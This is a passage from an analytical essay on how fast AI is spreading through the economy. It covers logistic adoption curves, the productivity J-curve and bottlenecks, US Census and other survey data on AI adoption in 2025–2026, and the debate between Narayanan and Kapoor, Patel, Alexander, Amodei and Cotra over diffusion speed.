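Here *s*(*t*) is the share of eventual users who have adopted the technology by time *t*. The midpoint *t*₀ is the time when that share reaches one half, and *k* sets the speed of adoption. The expression exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

To find when adoption reaches a given share, one solves the formula for *t*:

*t* = *t*₀ + (1/*k*) × ln(*s* / (1 − *s*))

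At 10% adoption, *s*/(1 − *s*) is 1/9, and its natural logarithm is about −2.2. At 90%, the ratio is 9 and its logarithm is about 2.2. The logarithms differ by about 4.4, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/*k* years. That is ten years if *k* is 0.44 a year and forty if *k* is 0.11.

Devine's figures allow a rough estimate for factory motors. If motors reached half of all capacity in 1920 and their ceiling was 100%, their 78% share in 1929 implies a *k* of about 0.14. At that rate, they would take about 31 years to go from 10% to 90%. This estimate excludes any further time that factories needed to use the motors well.

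The formula is much less useful for prediction, because early data do not show where the curve will level off. Suppose two technologies each have 1% of all possible users and a *k* of 0.4, but the first will eventually reach everyone and the second only 20%. After four years, the first has reached 4.8% and the second 4.1%, a difference a survey could easily miss. After ten years, they have reached 36% and 15%.

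The ceiling may also move. In the theoretical model in *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026), it rises as related technologies develop, so growth can stop for a while and then resume. The curve is also better at describing how many people use a technology than how much they use it. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that technologies do not follow a logistic path once intensity of use is included. An S-curve fitted to past adoption can't explain why *k* was low, so it gives no independent reason to expect a low *k* for AI.

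### Why productivity may fall before it rises

Even after firms adopt a technology, official statistics may show no benefit for years. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a general-purpose technology, firms have to invest in new procedures, training and ways of organising work. Statisticians count the employee time this takes as an input, but mostly do not count the better way of working it produces as output.

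A company might have 100 workers who each produce one unit a day. For a year, it assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures, so output falls to 90 units a day and measured productivity drops by 10%. The next year, all 100 return to production and make 120 units a day, and measured productivity rises by a third. If statisticians had counted the redesign as a product worth ten units a day, productivity wouldn't have fallen in the first year. They would also have counted the new procedures as capital in the second year, which would have made the later rise smaller. The J-curve is named after this dip followed by a longer rise.

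Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that if official statistics had included the intangible investment that went with computer hardware and software, measured American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been about 16% higher. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* connects David's work with the idea that learning and investment can make an innovation seem to hurt productivity at first.

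The J-curve supports the claim that large benefits come only after a long period of adaptation. It also makes weak productivity growth a poor test of whether firms are adapting, because they could be changing quickly while the figures stay flat. If so, the transition might be harder to see coming than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A dip in productivity is not evidence of future gains either, since a company that wastes a year on a failed reorganisation would have the same dip.

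### Bottlenecks

Some effects of a technology stay small even after everyone has adopted it and finished reorganising. Suppose a legal case takes ten weeks, eight to prepare documents and two for the judge to decide. If AI makes the preparation ten times faster, it takes 0.8 weeks and the whole case takes 2.8, which is about 3.6 times faster than before.

In general, if a share *p* of the time becomes *m* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

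1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*m*)

With *p* at 80%, the factor cannot exceed 5, because the judge's two weeks remain even if preparation takes no time. Further improvements in AI also save less and less time. If preparation became twenty times faster instead of ten, the case would still take 2.4 weeks. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component can speed up a whole program.

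The economist Charles Jones applies the same idea to whole economies, and calls the slow tasks "weak links". In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), he and Christopher Tonetti project that automation will speed up economic growth, but only gradually, because the tasks people still do limit output.

How much the unimproved tasks hold back output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for too little of another. In the standard model, if the elasticity is one half, output follows the same formula as the length of the legal case, where *p* is now the improved tasks' initial share of costs. Unlimited improvement in tasks with an 80% share can then raise output at most fivefold. If the elasticity is three quarters, the limit is 125-fold, and if it is one or more, there is no limit. The bottleneck argument is therefore strong for a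 court, where more documents cannot replace a decision, but weaker for an economy in which people can buy something else when one service remains slow and expensive.

A bottleneck is different from a delay in adoption. If half of all lawyers have not yet learnt to use an AI tool, the problem will go away as they learn. If every lawyer uses it well and cases still wait for judges, further adoption will not help. In the earlier formula for impact, *K* × *s*(*t*), a bottleneck lowers *K*, the full effect, while a delay makes *s*(*t*) rise more slowly. A forecaster who confuses the two could mistake a permanent limit for a temporary one, or the reverse.

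It is often hard to tell a bottleneck from a delay in historical data. Twenty years after factories began to use electric motors, either could have explained the small gains. The layout of the old buildings was a bottleneck while owners kept it, and became a delay once they could redesign the buildings. Similarly, whether judges are a bottleneck or a delay depends on whether a society is willing to change how courts decide cases.

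### How well the comparison fits AI

Electricity, computers and the internet are a very small sample, and they are not independent, since computers needed electricity and the internet needed computers. They show that a powerful technology can take decades to change an economy, but not how often this happens.

David also had a reason to choose a slow case, because he wanted to explain slow productivity growth. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, a later paper, defends his comparison against sceptics who argue that electrification and computerisation have little in common. Even if that defence succeeds, it shows only that computers resembled electricity. Large datasets don't rely on one chosen case, but they are biased in the other direction. They contain technologies that eventually spread to many countries and leave out failures such as supersonic passenger flight, which makes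 technologies in general seem to spread faster than they do.

The length of a lag also depends on when one starts counting. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, just over 20 years after 1973, when Fink and colleagues date the invention of the personal computer, but more than 40 years after the first commercial computers. Fink and colleagues also count from 1973 for electric cars, based on a General Motors prototype, although electric cars were on American streets before 1900. For AI, the count could begin with the first neural networks in the 1950s or with ChatGPT in November 2022. If it begins in the 1950s, the lag has already lasted decades, and anyone who forecasts several more needs a reason to start counting later, such as the claim that language models are a new technology in their own right.

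Existing infrastructure is a stronger objection. Electrification needed power stations, wires and motors, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days because the internet was already there. WIPO names infrastructure as a main reason why some technologies spread quickly and others, such as electric cars, which need charging stations, do not. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that adoption has become faster. They argue that comparisons between generative AI and the personal computer ignore how many hours people use each and how much more a computer cost. This is a fair criticism of user counts, so better evidence has to come from how deeply people and firms now use AI. But a company that adopts AI can still skip much of the physical installation that took up so much of electrification, even if it has to reorganise.

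Reorganisation is also where AI differs most from the earlier technologies, because AI systems can already do some of the work, whereas people had to do all of it in every historical case. The time reorganisation took in the past is therefore a good guide if the slow part is getting people to agree, but only a rough upper limit if AI can do much of the work.

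## How far AI has spread by late 2026

At the end of 2025, three American surveys put AI adoption at 18%, 41% and 78%. All three figures may be accurate, because the surveys measured different things. Much of the dispute about how fast AI is spreading comes from confusing four quantities: how many people have access to AI, how many use it, how intensively they use it, and how much work organisations have changed because of it.

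A law firm that buys an AI tool for 100 lawyers has given 100 people access. If 40 of them have tried it and 12 open it every day, most of the users are light users. None of these numbers measures whether the firm now staffs its cases differently. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about daily reliance and reorganisation, not about how many people have tried a tool.

### Access

In most countries, anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot, so access at work is more informative. Allen's Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), compares the three surveys and takes its figures for workplace access from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs among senior executives. In November 2025, firms using some form of AI employed 78% of the American workforce, and firms using language models employed 54%. Allen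 treats the survey as an upper bound on access to AI tools at work. It counts a company's whole staff even if only one department uses AI, so it includes employees without access.

People with similar access can still use AI very differently. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) analysed a million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from more than 150 countries. They divided each country's share of Claude's use by its share of the working-age population, so 1 means average use. Israel scored 7 and Singapore 4.6, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Use rose with national income, as it did with the older technologies that Comin and Mestieri studied. The index covers only one company's product, so a country that prefers another chatbot will score too low.

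### The number of users

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, or roughly one in seven people worldwide, including those who asked it only one question in a week.

Allen's three surveys give a better picture of use at work, but only for the United States:

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey, December 2025 | Firms of all sizes | Firms that had used AI in the past two weeks | 18% |
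| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Individuals | Workers who used generative AI for work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Senior executives | The share of the workforce at firms that used AI | 78% |

Estimates of AI adoption vary partly because firms differ in size. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of the total, but they employ 56% of workers and use AI the most. Suppose an economy has nine five-person firms that don't use AI and one 55-person firm where 20 people do. Then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 20% of workers use it, and 55% work at a firm that has adopted it.

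Firm size explains less of the gap than this example suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses about 117,000 responses to an AI supplement that the US Census Bureau added to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey between November 2025 and February 2026. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the share using AI from 18% to 32%, still far below the 78% from executives. The rest of the gap must come from who answered and how they understood the question. Allen suggests that firms may take the Census question to mean substantial use, and that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. About 10% of firms in the Census survey said they did not know. Only around one firm in ten responded to the supplement, so those that did may differ from those that didn't.

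The choice of sample can raise the figure further. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, reports that 69% of nearly 6,000 firms in four countries used AI, based on a survey of executives between November 2025 and January 2026. The national figures ranged from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States, according to Business Standard's *AI's productivity promise remains elusive for 90% executives, study finds*. In an August 2026 survey of 2,473 small business owners, 86% used AI, up from 56% in 2024, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). All of these owners had been through a Goldman Sachs programme for entrepreneurs, so they are probably more ambitious than most, and the bank does not claim that they represent American small businesses.

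The Census survey is the most useful source for tracking change over time because the Bureau repeats it every two weeks, but the Bureau has changed the question twice. From September 2023, it asked firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks in "producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025, the Bureau began to ask about use in any business function, including tasks such as drafting emails, and the figure jumped to about 18%. Part of the rise from 3.7% to the latest figure therefore comes from the change in wording. In manufacturing, the new question alone raised the reported rate by 159%.

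Under the new wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The wording changed a second time that month, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". From 19 October, the Bureau asked firms whether they had used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

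In the first survey after that change, 24.2% of firms said yes. But the share that did not know rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share saying yes rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. The new term may have confused some firms, but the data do not establish this. In the next survey, covering the two weeks to 1 November, 25.0% of firms said yes.

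Short-term changes in this series have misled people before. In September 2025, the investment company Apollo published a chart of the Census data in which adoption by large firms appeared to be falling. Willison's update a year later showed that, on the broader question, use among firms with at least 250 employees had risen from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

Adoption also varies by industry. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put adoption in early May at 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail. Health care, which Narayanan and Kapoor use as an example of slow diffusion, is slightly ahead of the average. In early October 2026, 27.6% of businesses in health care and social assistance used AI. Nursing homes and other residential facilities used it at about half the rate of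 doctors' offices and other outpatient services. However, a clinic that uses AI only to write appointment reminders counts the same as one that uses it for diagnosis, and the health care and social assistance category also includes child care.

### A projection from the Census figures

The logistic curve offers a rough way to turn these figures into a forecast. Its constant *k* measures the speed of adoption, and two observations are enough to calculate it if one assumes that every firm will eventually use AI. With the rounded Census figures of 18% for November 2025 and 22% for July 2026, *k* is 0.38 a year, and use would reach 90% of firms about nine years later, in 2035. The October figure shortens the forecast by about two years, and other pairs of surveys from the same series give very different results:

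| First survey | Second survey | *k* per year | Years from second survey to 90% of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18%, November 2025 | 22%, July 2026 | 0.38 | 9 |
| 17.3%, 16 November 2025 | 24.6%, 4 October 2026 | 0.50 | 6.6 |
| 17.3%, 16 November 2025 | 17.5%, 8 February 2026 | 0.06 | 62 |
| 21.5%, 12 July 2026 | 24.6%, 4 October 2026 | 0.76 | 4.4 |

The same calculation in February 2026 would have suggested that American firms needed most of the century to adopt AI, but much of the difference is probably noise. The reported share fell from 18.9% to 17.5% within two weeks that winter, and so many firms are unlikely to have suddenly given up on AI. A line through all 24 surveys from November to October gives a *k* of 0.50, the same as the first and last surveys alone. The old question gives a similar value, about 0.53 for the two years to late 2025, so 0.5 is a reasonable estimate of the recent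 speed.

The ceiling is much harder to estimate. Many American firms are tiny, and some, such as a roofer with two employees, may never need AI. If only half of all firms will ever use it, the same two surveys from November and October imply a *k* of 0.69 and a curve that levels off at 50%. The forecast for October 2027 would then be 33% of firms, compared with 35% if the ceiling is 100%. A year later the gap would be about eight percentage points. Data from 2026 therefore cannot show whether nearly all firms will adopt AI.

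Firms' plans are useful for predicting adoption over shorter periods. In the Census supplement, firms' answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and the actual share in July 2026 was close to that. Allen also found that adoption by mid-2025 matched what firms had planned at the start of that year. But firms know far less about 2033 than about their budgets for the next six months.

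Even an accurate forecast would cover only how many firms use AI at least once in two weeks. If 90% of firms did so in 2033, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that deeper changes will take decades.

### How much people use it

In the Real-Time Population Survey of November 2025, 12% of American workers had used generative AI for work every day of the previous week, and 35% had used it at least once. Both shares had grown by about a third in a year, but so had the total number of users, so daily users remained about 29% of all users. AI had reached many more workers, but the typical user was not noticeably more likely to use it daily.

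Surveys of time spent using AI are consistent with light use. More than two thirds of the executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues used AI in a typical week, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours, or just under 4% of a 40-hour week. They were mostly chief executives and finance managers, whose days are full of meetings. Programmers and customer service staff may use AI far more, so this figure is not a reliable estimate for all workers.

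Firms that use AI also tend to limit it to a few purposes. In the Census supplement, which covered 15 business functions, 57% of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52%, and production and distribution were among the least common. Workers mostly used AI to write or edit text. About two thirds of adopters used AI only to help people with tasks, not to take over existing tasks or create new ones. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% said they had replaced only a small number.

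Anthropic's data show an increase in delegation, but they cover only people who already use its products. Between late 2024 and August 2025, the share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a complete task rose from 27% to 39%. Automation accounted for 77% of use among businesses that connected their own software to Claude. Appel and colleagues suggest that delegation may have grown because the models improved or because people learnt to trust them with more. The data do not distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for how quickly use might deepen. The researchers also used a newer model to classify the August conversations, but the rise was still significant when they used the older one.

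Some firms will need a lot of preparation before they can use AI more ambitiously. The same report found that complex tasks depended on giving Claude the right background information, and suggested that companies may have to modernise their data before they can provide it. Price seemed to matter less, because businesses often used Claude for relatively expensive tasks.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest pieces of evidence on intensity of use is that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users opened a reasoning model on a given day in 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they report that use of these models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses automatically between a quick answer and longer reasoning, so users no longer had to learn when a reasoning model was worth the wait. The earlier figure was low partly because most people ignored the menu for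 choosing a model. This fits their view that products matter as much as models, but it also means that a developer can remove some obstacles to deeper use in a day.

### What changes after adoption

Programming offers an early look at what happens when people use AI intensively. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that 802 developers produced 2.09 times as many pull requests (sets of changes submitted to a project) after adopting AI tools. In September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%.

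Bottlenecks may explain the difference. A rise of 180% means programmers write code 2.8 times as fast. If coding took up 36% of the work on a release and nothing else sped up, Amdahl's law would predict 30% more releases. The other 64% might consist of deciding what to build, testing it, and reviewing other people's changes. This is only an illustration, because 180% is the largest effect in the study, not an average. Developers may also have used the extra code to make each release better instead of making more of them.

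Monsanto, in *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*, mentions a contrary result from 2025, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down. The tools have since improved, but the studies also measured different things. A developer can submit twice as many changes and still spend longer on each finished piece of work.

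Evidence of reorganisation in other kinds of work is scarcer. Of the Goldman Sachs alumni, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. The AI users among them are applying it to more consequential work. The share using it for financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, though about three quarters had no formal policy on how employees should use it. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

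#### Productivity

In the NBER survey, 89% of executives said AI had not changed their firm's productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. The average gain was about 0.29% over the whole period. Executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.25%.

According to Business Today's *AI could deliver double digit productivity gains*, Morgan Stanley interviewed more than 1,700 executives in October 2025 and April 2026. Their average estimates of productivity gains over 12 months ranged from 8.2% to 12.3% across ten groups of industries. That is about 30 to 40 times the average in the NBER survey, over a period one-third as long.

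Differences between the samples are unlikely to explain such a gap on their own. Executives may have been thinking only of the tasks they use AI for. If a firm uses AI for 5% of its work and becomes 10% more productive at that work, its total output rises by 0.5%. An executive at that firm could report 10% or 0.5%, depending on how she understood the question. Sales per employee is closer to what economists mean by productivity, so the NBER survey is the better guide to the whole economy.

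National data support the lower estimates. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had only a small effect on total productivity growth so far. American productivity has grown faster recently, but they think this is probably because of factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They also find that adoption is growing rapidly, although most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

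Small gains so far do not rule out large ones later, as the J-curve illustrates. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysed nearly 500,000 transcripts of company earnings calls. Monsanto reports that about 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity were about the future, compared with 74% of other sentences about productivity. This is consistent with large later gains, since companies investing heavily would talk this way, but it cannot confirm them because companies with no results to show would do the same.

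#### Employment

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI had affected their total number of employees over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% reported an increase, 2.6% a decrease and 94.6% no change. Two years later, after adoption had grown considerably, the figures were 2.3%, 2.0% and 95.7%. Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar for small and large firms. In the NBER survey, more than 90% of executives likewise reported no effect on employment over three years.

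*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms were more likely to report job cuts because of AI if they used it in more business functions and had invested more in adapting their operations. It found no significant link between cuts and the number of tasks for which workers used AI once it took those factors into account. This is consistent with the idea that reorganisation, rather than individual use, changes employment. But the finding is a correlation, and firms that were already planning to cut staff may have been more willing to invest in AI.

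The strongest evidence that AI has affected jobs concerns young workers. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find widespread displacement across the workforce.

That result can be consistent with the surveys of firms. Suppose young people in exposed occupations would otherwise make up 2% of all employees. A 19% shortfall among them would reduce total employment by less than 0.4%, which is easy to miss in answers about total headcount. A company can also stop hiring graduates without dismissing anyone, and its managers may not attribute this to AI. But other causes could also affect these occupations, such as the end of the hiring boom in technology after the pandemic. Carollo and colleagues judge the evidence on the labour market as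 a whole to be small and somewhat mixed.

Executives expect larger changes. In the NBER survey, they predicted that AI would reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American employees who answered the same question expected a rise of 0.5%. Neither forecast covers jobs at companies that do not exist yet.

### Is AI spreading unusually fast?

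Appel and colleagues open their report by describing the speed of AI adoption as unprecedented. They cite a Gallup poll in which 40% of American employees used AI at work in 2025, twice the share in 2023. They say the internet took about five years to reach adoption rates that AI reached in two, and that personal computers took 20 years from their mass-market launch to reach most American homes. They attribute AI's faster spread to existing digital infrastructure and to people being able to use it simply by typing or speaking. The report comes from Anthropic, which sells AI, but academic surveys such as the Real-Time Population Survey also show rapid growth in the number of users.

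Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment is different from diffusion. They mainly criticize a widely shared chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than several well-known internet services. They call the comparison unfair because Instagram, Facebook and Twitter became useful only once a person's friends had joined, Spotify at first required an invitation, and Netflix began with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. Pokémon Go and Threads grew as fast as ChatGPT or faster, and Threads turned out to be "something of a dud".

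They also argue that the chart ends too soon. Two months is long enough for curious people to try a tool, but not for anyone to rebuild their work around it. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently grown only from 100 million to 200 million users, so growth had slowed.

The objection to the comparison still holds, but user growth did not stay flat. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 are six times the later of those two figures, even if the counts do not all use the same definition of a user. Threads is therefore a poor parallel. ChatGPT kept growing long after its novelty had worn off, which suggests that many people found lasting uses for it, but user counts do not measure how much those people changed their work as a result.

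American firms are adopting AI with a *k* of about 0.5, more than three times the figure of about 0.14 for factories' switch to electric motors, but the two figures measure different things. The one for motors is based on their share of all machine power, so a factory with one motor among many steam-driven machines added almost nothing to the total. The Census survey, by contrast, counts a firm as a full adopter if it uses AI to write one advertisement in two weeks. A proper comparison would use the share of all work that firms do with AI. No survey measures this directly, but the figures on hours and business functions suggest that it is still small.

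AI is gaining users quickly, but there is only weak evidence that people are rapidly reorganising around it. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but it would also be true early in a much faster transition, because people have to start using a tool before they can reorganise around it. Their argument would be harder to defend if the share of users who rely on AI every day began to climb, or if many more firms started using it in production and other core functions.

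In September 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan promised an in-depth analysis of the speed of diffusion. They returned to the subject in May 2026, in their reply to Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view of the labour market. Thompson pointed to ordinary economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. These figures count against claims that AI is already eliminating office work on a large scale, but they are less useful for judging the speed of diffusion, since reorganisation can be under way before national statistics reflect it.

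## Whether more capable AI would remove the barriers

People may use AI lightly because organisations are slow to change, or because AI cannot yet do enough of their work. Both explanations fit the surveys of 2025 and 2026. If organisations are the main obstacle, better models will change little, but if the main obstacle is what AI cannot yet do, adoption could speed up abruptly once developers add the missing capabilities.

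### An AI that could learn the job

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people who blame slow diffusion for AI's limited impact outside programming are making excuses for models that lack the capabilities most of the economy would pay for.

Patel's main comparison, which he takes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, is with skilled and enterprising immigrants. They find a place in a new economy almost immediately, so an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would have the same skills, could too. Patel thinks an AGI would be easier to hire and onboard than a person, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes and learn from the copies of itself that already worked there. Employers also struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones, but a company that had vetted one AI worker could start as many copies as it wanted.

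Patel thinks current models cannot learn on the job as people do. A biologist once told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. But Patel argues that it isn't worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, when a human assistant can learn both from a few words of correction. He expects models to take another five to ten years to reach human level at this ability, called "continual learning". He therefore agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will not transform the economy within a few years, but expects it to spread very quickly once models can learn this way.

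Patel also cites AI companies' low revenue as evidence that the models aren't good enough. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would pay trillions for AI that could do their jobs. He put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below those wages, which exaggerates the gap. A ten-thousandth of $30 trillion is $3 billion, and Anthropic alone was earning about three times that by the end of 2025. The gap was still enormous, but it doesn't establish that the models fall short, because revenue would be just as low if they were good enough and compliance departments kept them out.

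The argument therefore depends on the comparison with immigrants, which works best for jobs that don't require a license. A foreign programmer can start as soon as she has a work permit, but a foreign surgeon, however skilled, generally has to requalify before she can operate in the United States. A court can also hold a human employee responsible. If a vetted AI worker has a blind spot, all its copies have it, while a hundred human employees make different mistakes.

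Firms can hire quickly because a new employee fits into the existing organisation. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor also avoided reorganising, but they gained almost nothing. An AI that fitted into human jobs might likewise spread fast and still leave most of its potential unused. Unlike the motor, though, an AI that did a whole job could save most of a salary even if nothing else in the firm changed.

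### The most aggressive adopters

Scott Alexander, a doctor and co-author of *AI 2027*, made a related case earlier in 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He describes AI as "near-trivial to integrate" because it is so general and in some ways so similar to a person. A lawyer can consult it much as she would a paralegal. Alexander thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals buying a sepsis predictor, but that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Doctors did not wait for their hospitals to approve ChatGPT. He cites a study, then a year old, in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions.

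Unless the two studies counted very different things, that figure is hard to reconcile with the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, in which 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk professions. They consider second opinions a sensible use because even unreliable AI is good at catching errors. Alexander's evidence shows that individuals can bypass an institution's slow purchasing process. But a doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still signs it herself, and her hospital employs the same people as before.

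Alexander also disputes that AI must learn slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so he attributes the two decades self-driving cars needed to inefficient learning. He sees no reason future systems could not learn from as little data as people do, or less.

A self-driving system that learned more efficiently would need fewer miles to become a good driver, but just as many to show in road tests that its failures were rare. Regulators don't ask a teenager for that evidence, but a teenager drives only one car. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, a fault that occurs once in a million hours will occur about once a day.

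### Companies built around AI

AI can spread even if slow companies don't change, as long as faster competitors replace them. A new firm has no old procedures to dismantle, just as a manufacturer who built a new factory in the 1920s had no line shafts to remove. The new firm could design every job around AI from the start and take customers from rivals that are still running pilot projects.

There is some evidence that start-ups adopt AI sooner than large companies. In *Dario Amodei*, an interview that Patel published in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said that start-ups adopt a product such as Claude Code, the company's programming agent, many months before a large food company does. He was not addressing whether early users win the market.

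Even successful newcomers need time to grow. Suppose firms built around AI have 1% of an industry's sales, and the ratio of their sales to older firms' sales doubles every year. They would reach half the market in about 6.6 years, or just over 11 if the ratio grew by 50% a year. Either would be much faster than the electrification of factories, and the older firms might speed up adoption by copying their rivals. But newcomers in law or medicine also face licensing rules, like those that Upsolve challenged without success.

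Narayanan raised another difficulty in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 Asterisk dialogue with Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He doubted that an AI could simply be good at running companies, because success in business requires an edge over competitors, who could use the same AI. This suggests that AI-run firms could not all beat one another, but they could still all beat a firm without AI. Narayanan accepts this and expects companies without AI to become as uncompetitive as companies without the internet are now, though he thinks the wider transformation will take decades.

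### Fast but not instant

When Patel raised his argument in the February interview, Amodei took a position between the two sides. He described two exponential curves, one for the capability of models and a slightly later one for their diffusion through the economy. He considers diffusion a real constraint that doesn't come only from the models' limitations, but thinks AI will still spread much faster than any earlier technology.

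Amodei's examples of delay are ordinary. Before a large company can use Claude Code, its lawyers have to approve the contract, the product has to pass security and compliance checks, and someone has to set it up for all the staff. An old program may need rewriting first, which he said the model can do, but only if someone tells it to.

These obstacles take months, not decades. But they mostly delay the start, and Amodei said much less about how long a company takes to reorganise afterwards. He also sells AI, so his investment decisions may be better evidence of what he believes than his statements, because an error in either direction would cost him money. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reports his warning that a company could go bankrupt if its growth forecasts were off by just a year. Amodei told Patel he was 90% confident that AI would amount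 to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, but he would not spend as if he knew when customers would pay for it.

### Whether AI has to learn in the real world

Narayanan's case for slow progress depends partly on his claim that AI systems must learn many skills by doing real tasks inside organisations. If they could learn those skills in a laboratory, a product might be nearly finished at release, and slow adoption would no longer hold back its improvement.

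Cotra thought developers might achieve this through transfer, where training on one kind of task improves performance on another. They can collect almost unlimited practice data from games, code and simulations. She suggested that after ten million rounds of video games, an AI might need only ten thousand real-world examples to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. The numbers are illustrative, but a reduction of that size would let an AI learn in a short pilot project what would otherwise take decades of learning from customers.

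Narayanan replied that the consequences of errors matter as well as the supply of data. He found AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop online, because a shopping agent's errors are costly. Cotra thought that one or two missing abilities might explain much of this unreliability, above all the ability to notice and correct one's own mistakes. If models reached human level at that, developers might not have to remove errors one at a time with huge amounts of data. Narayanan conceded that the gap between capability and reliability could close quickly, but he thought it probably would not.

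He was unusually specific about what would change his mind:

- developers create a real-world skill entirely or mostly in the laboratory, such as planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client;
- a small team builds an agent reliable enough for shopping, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell, since he did not expect cost to remain a barrier for long;
- a general personal assistant that can send emails and book flights works well straight away in 2025 or 2026;
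- AI systems inside AI companies quickly receive wide authority, including over large sums of money.

Cotra proposed most of these tests. She was less explicit about what would count against her own view, but she contrasted a world where one brilliant algorithm is enough with one where developers need billions of data points for every job. Evidence that developers still needed masses of data for each job would therefore support Narayanan's view.

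Patel points out that by late 2025 AI companies were paying for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People don't need special training for every program they use, so he concludes that the companies expected models to keep learning poorly from experience. Amodei explains the practice environments differently. Early language models trained on a narrow collection of texts did badly on anything else, and they began to generalise only when developers trained them on a broad sample of the internet. He says the practice environments are also meant to make training broad enough for models to generalise, and that skills learnt on tasks with checkable answers already carry over to other tasks.

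One could decide between these explanations by testing models on software unlike anything in their training. Outsiders can't easily do this, because they don't know what the training included. The slow gains in reliability that Rabanser and colleagues measured fit Narayanan's expectations better. But they tested ordinary agents, not agents designed, as Cotra had proposed, to check everything three times regardless of cost.

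### What greater skill would not settle

Some barriers would remain even if Cotra were right about learning. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made efficient, while regulation or some other outside constraint keeps the bottleneck in place.

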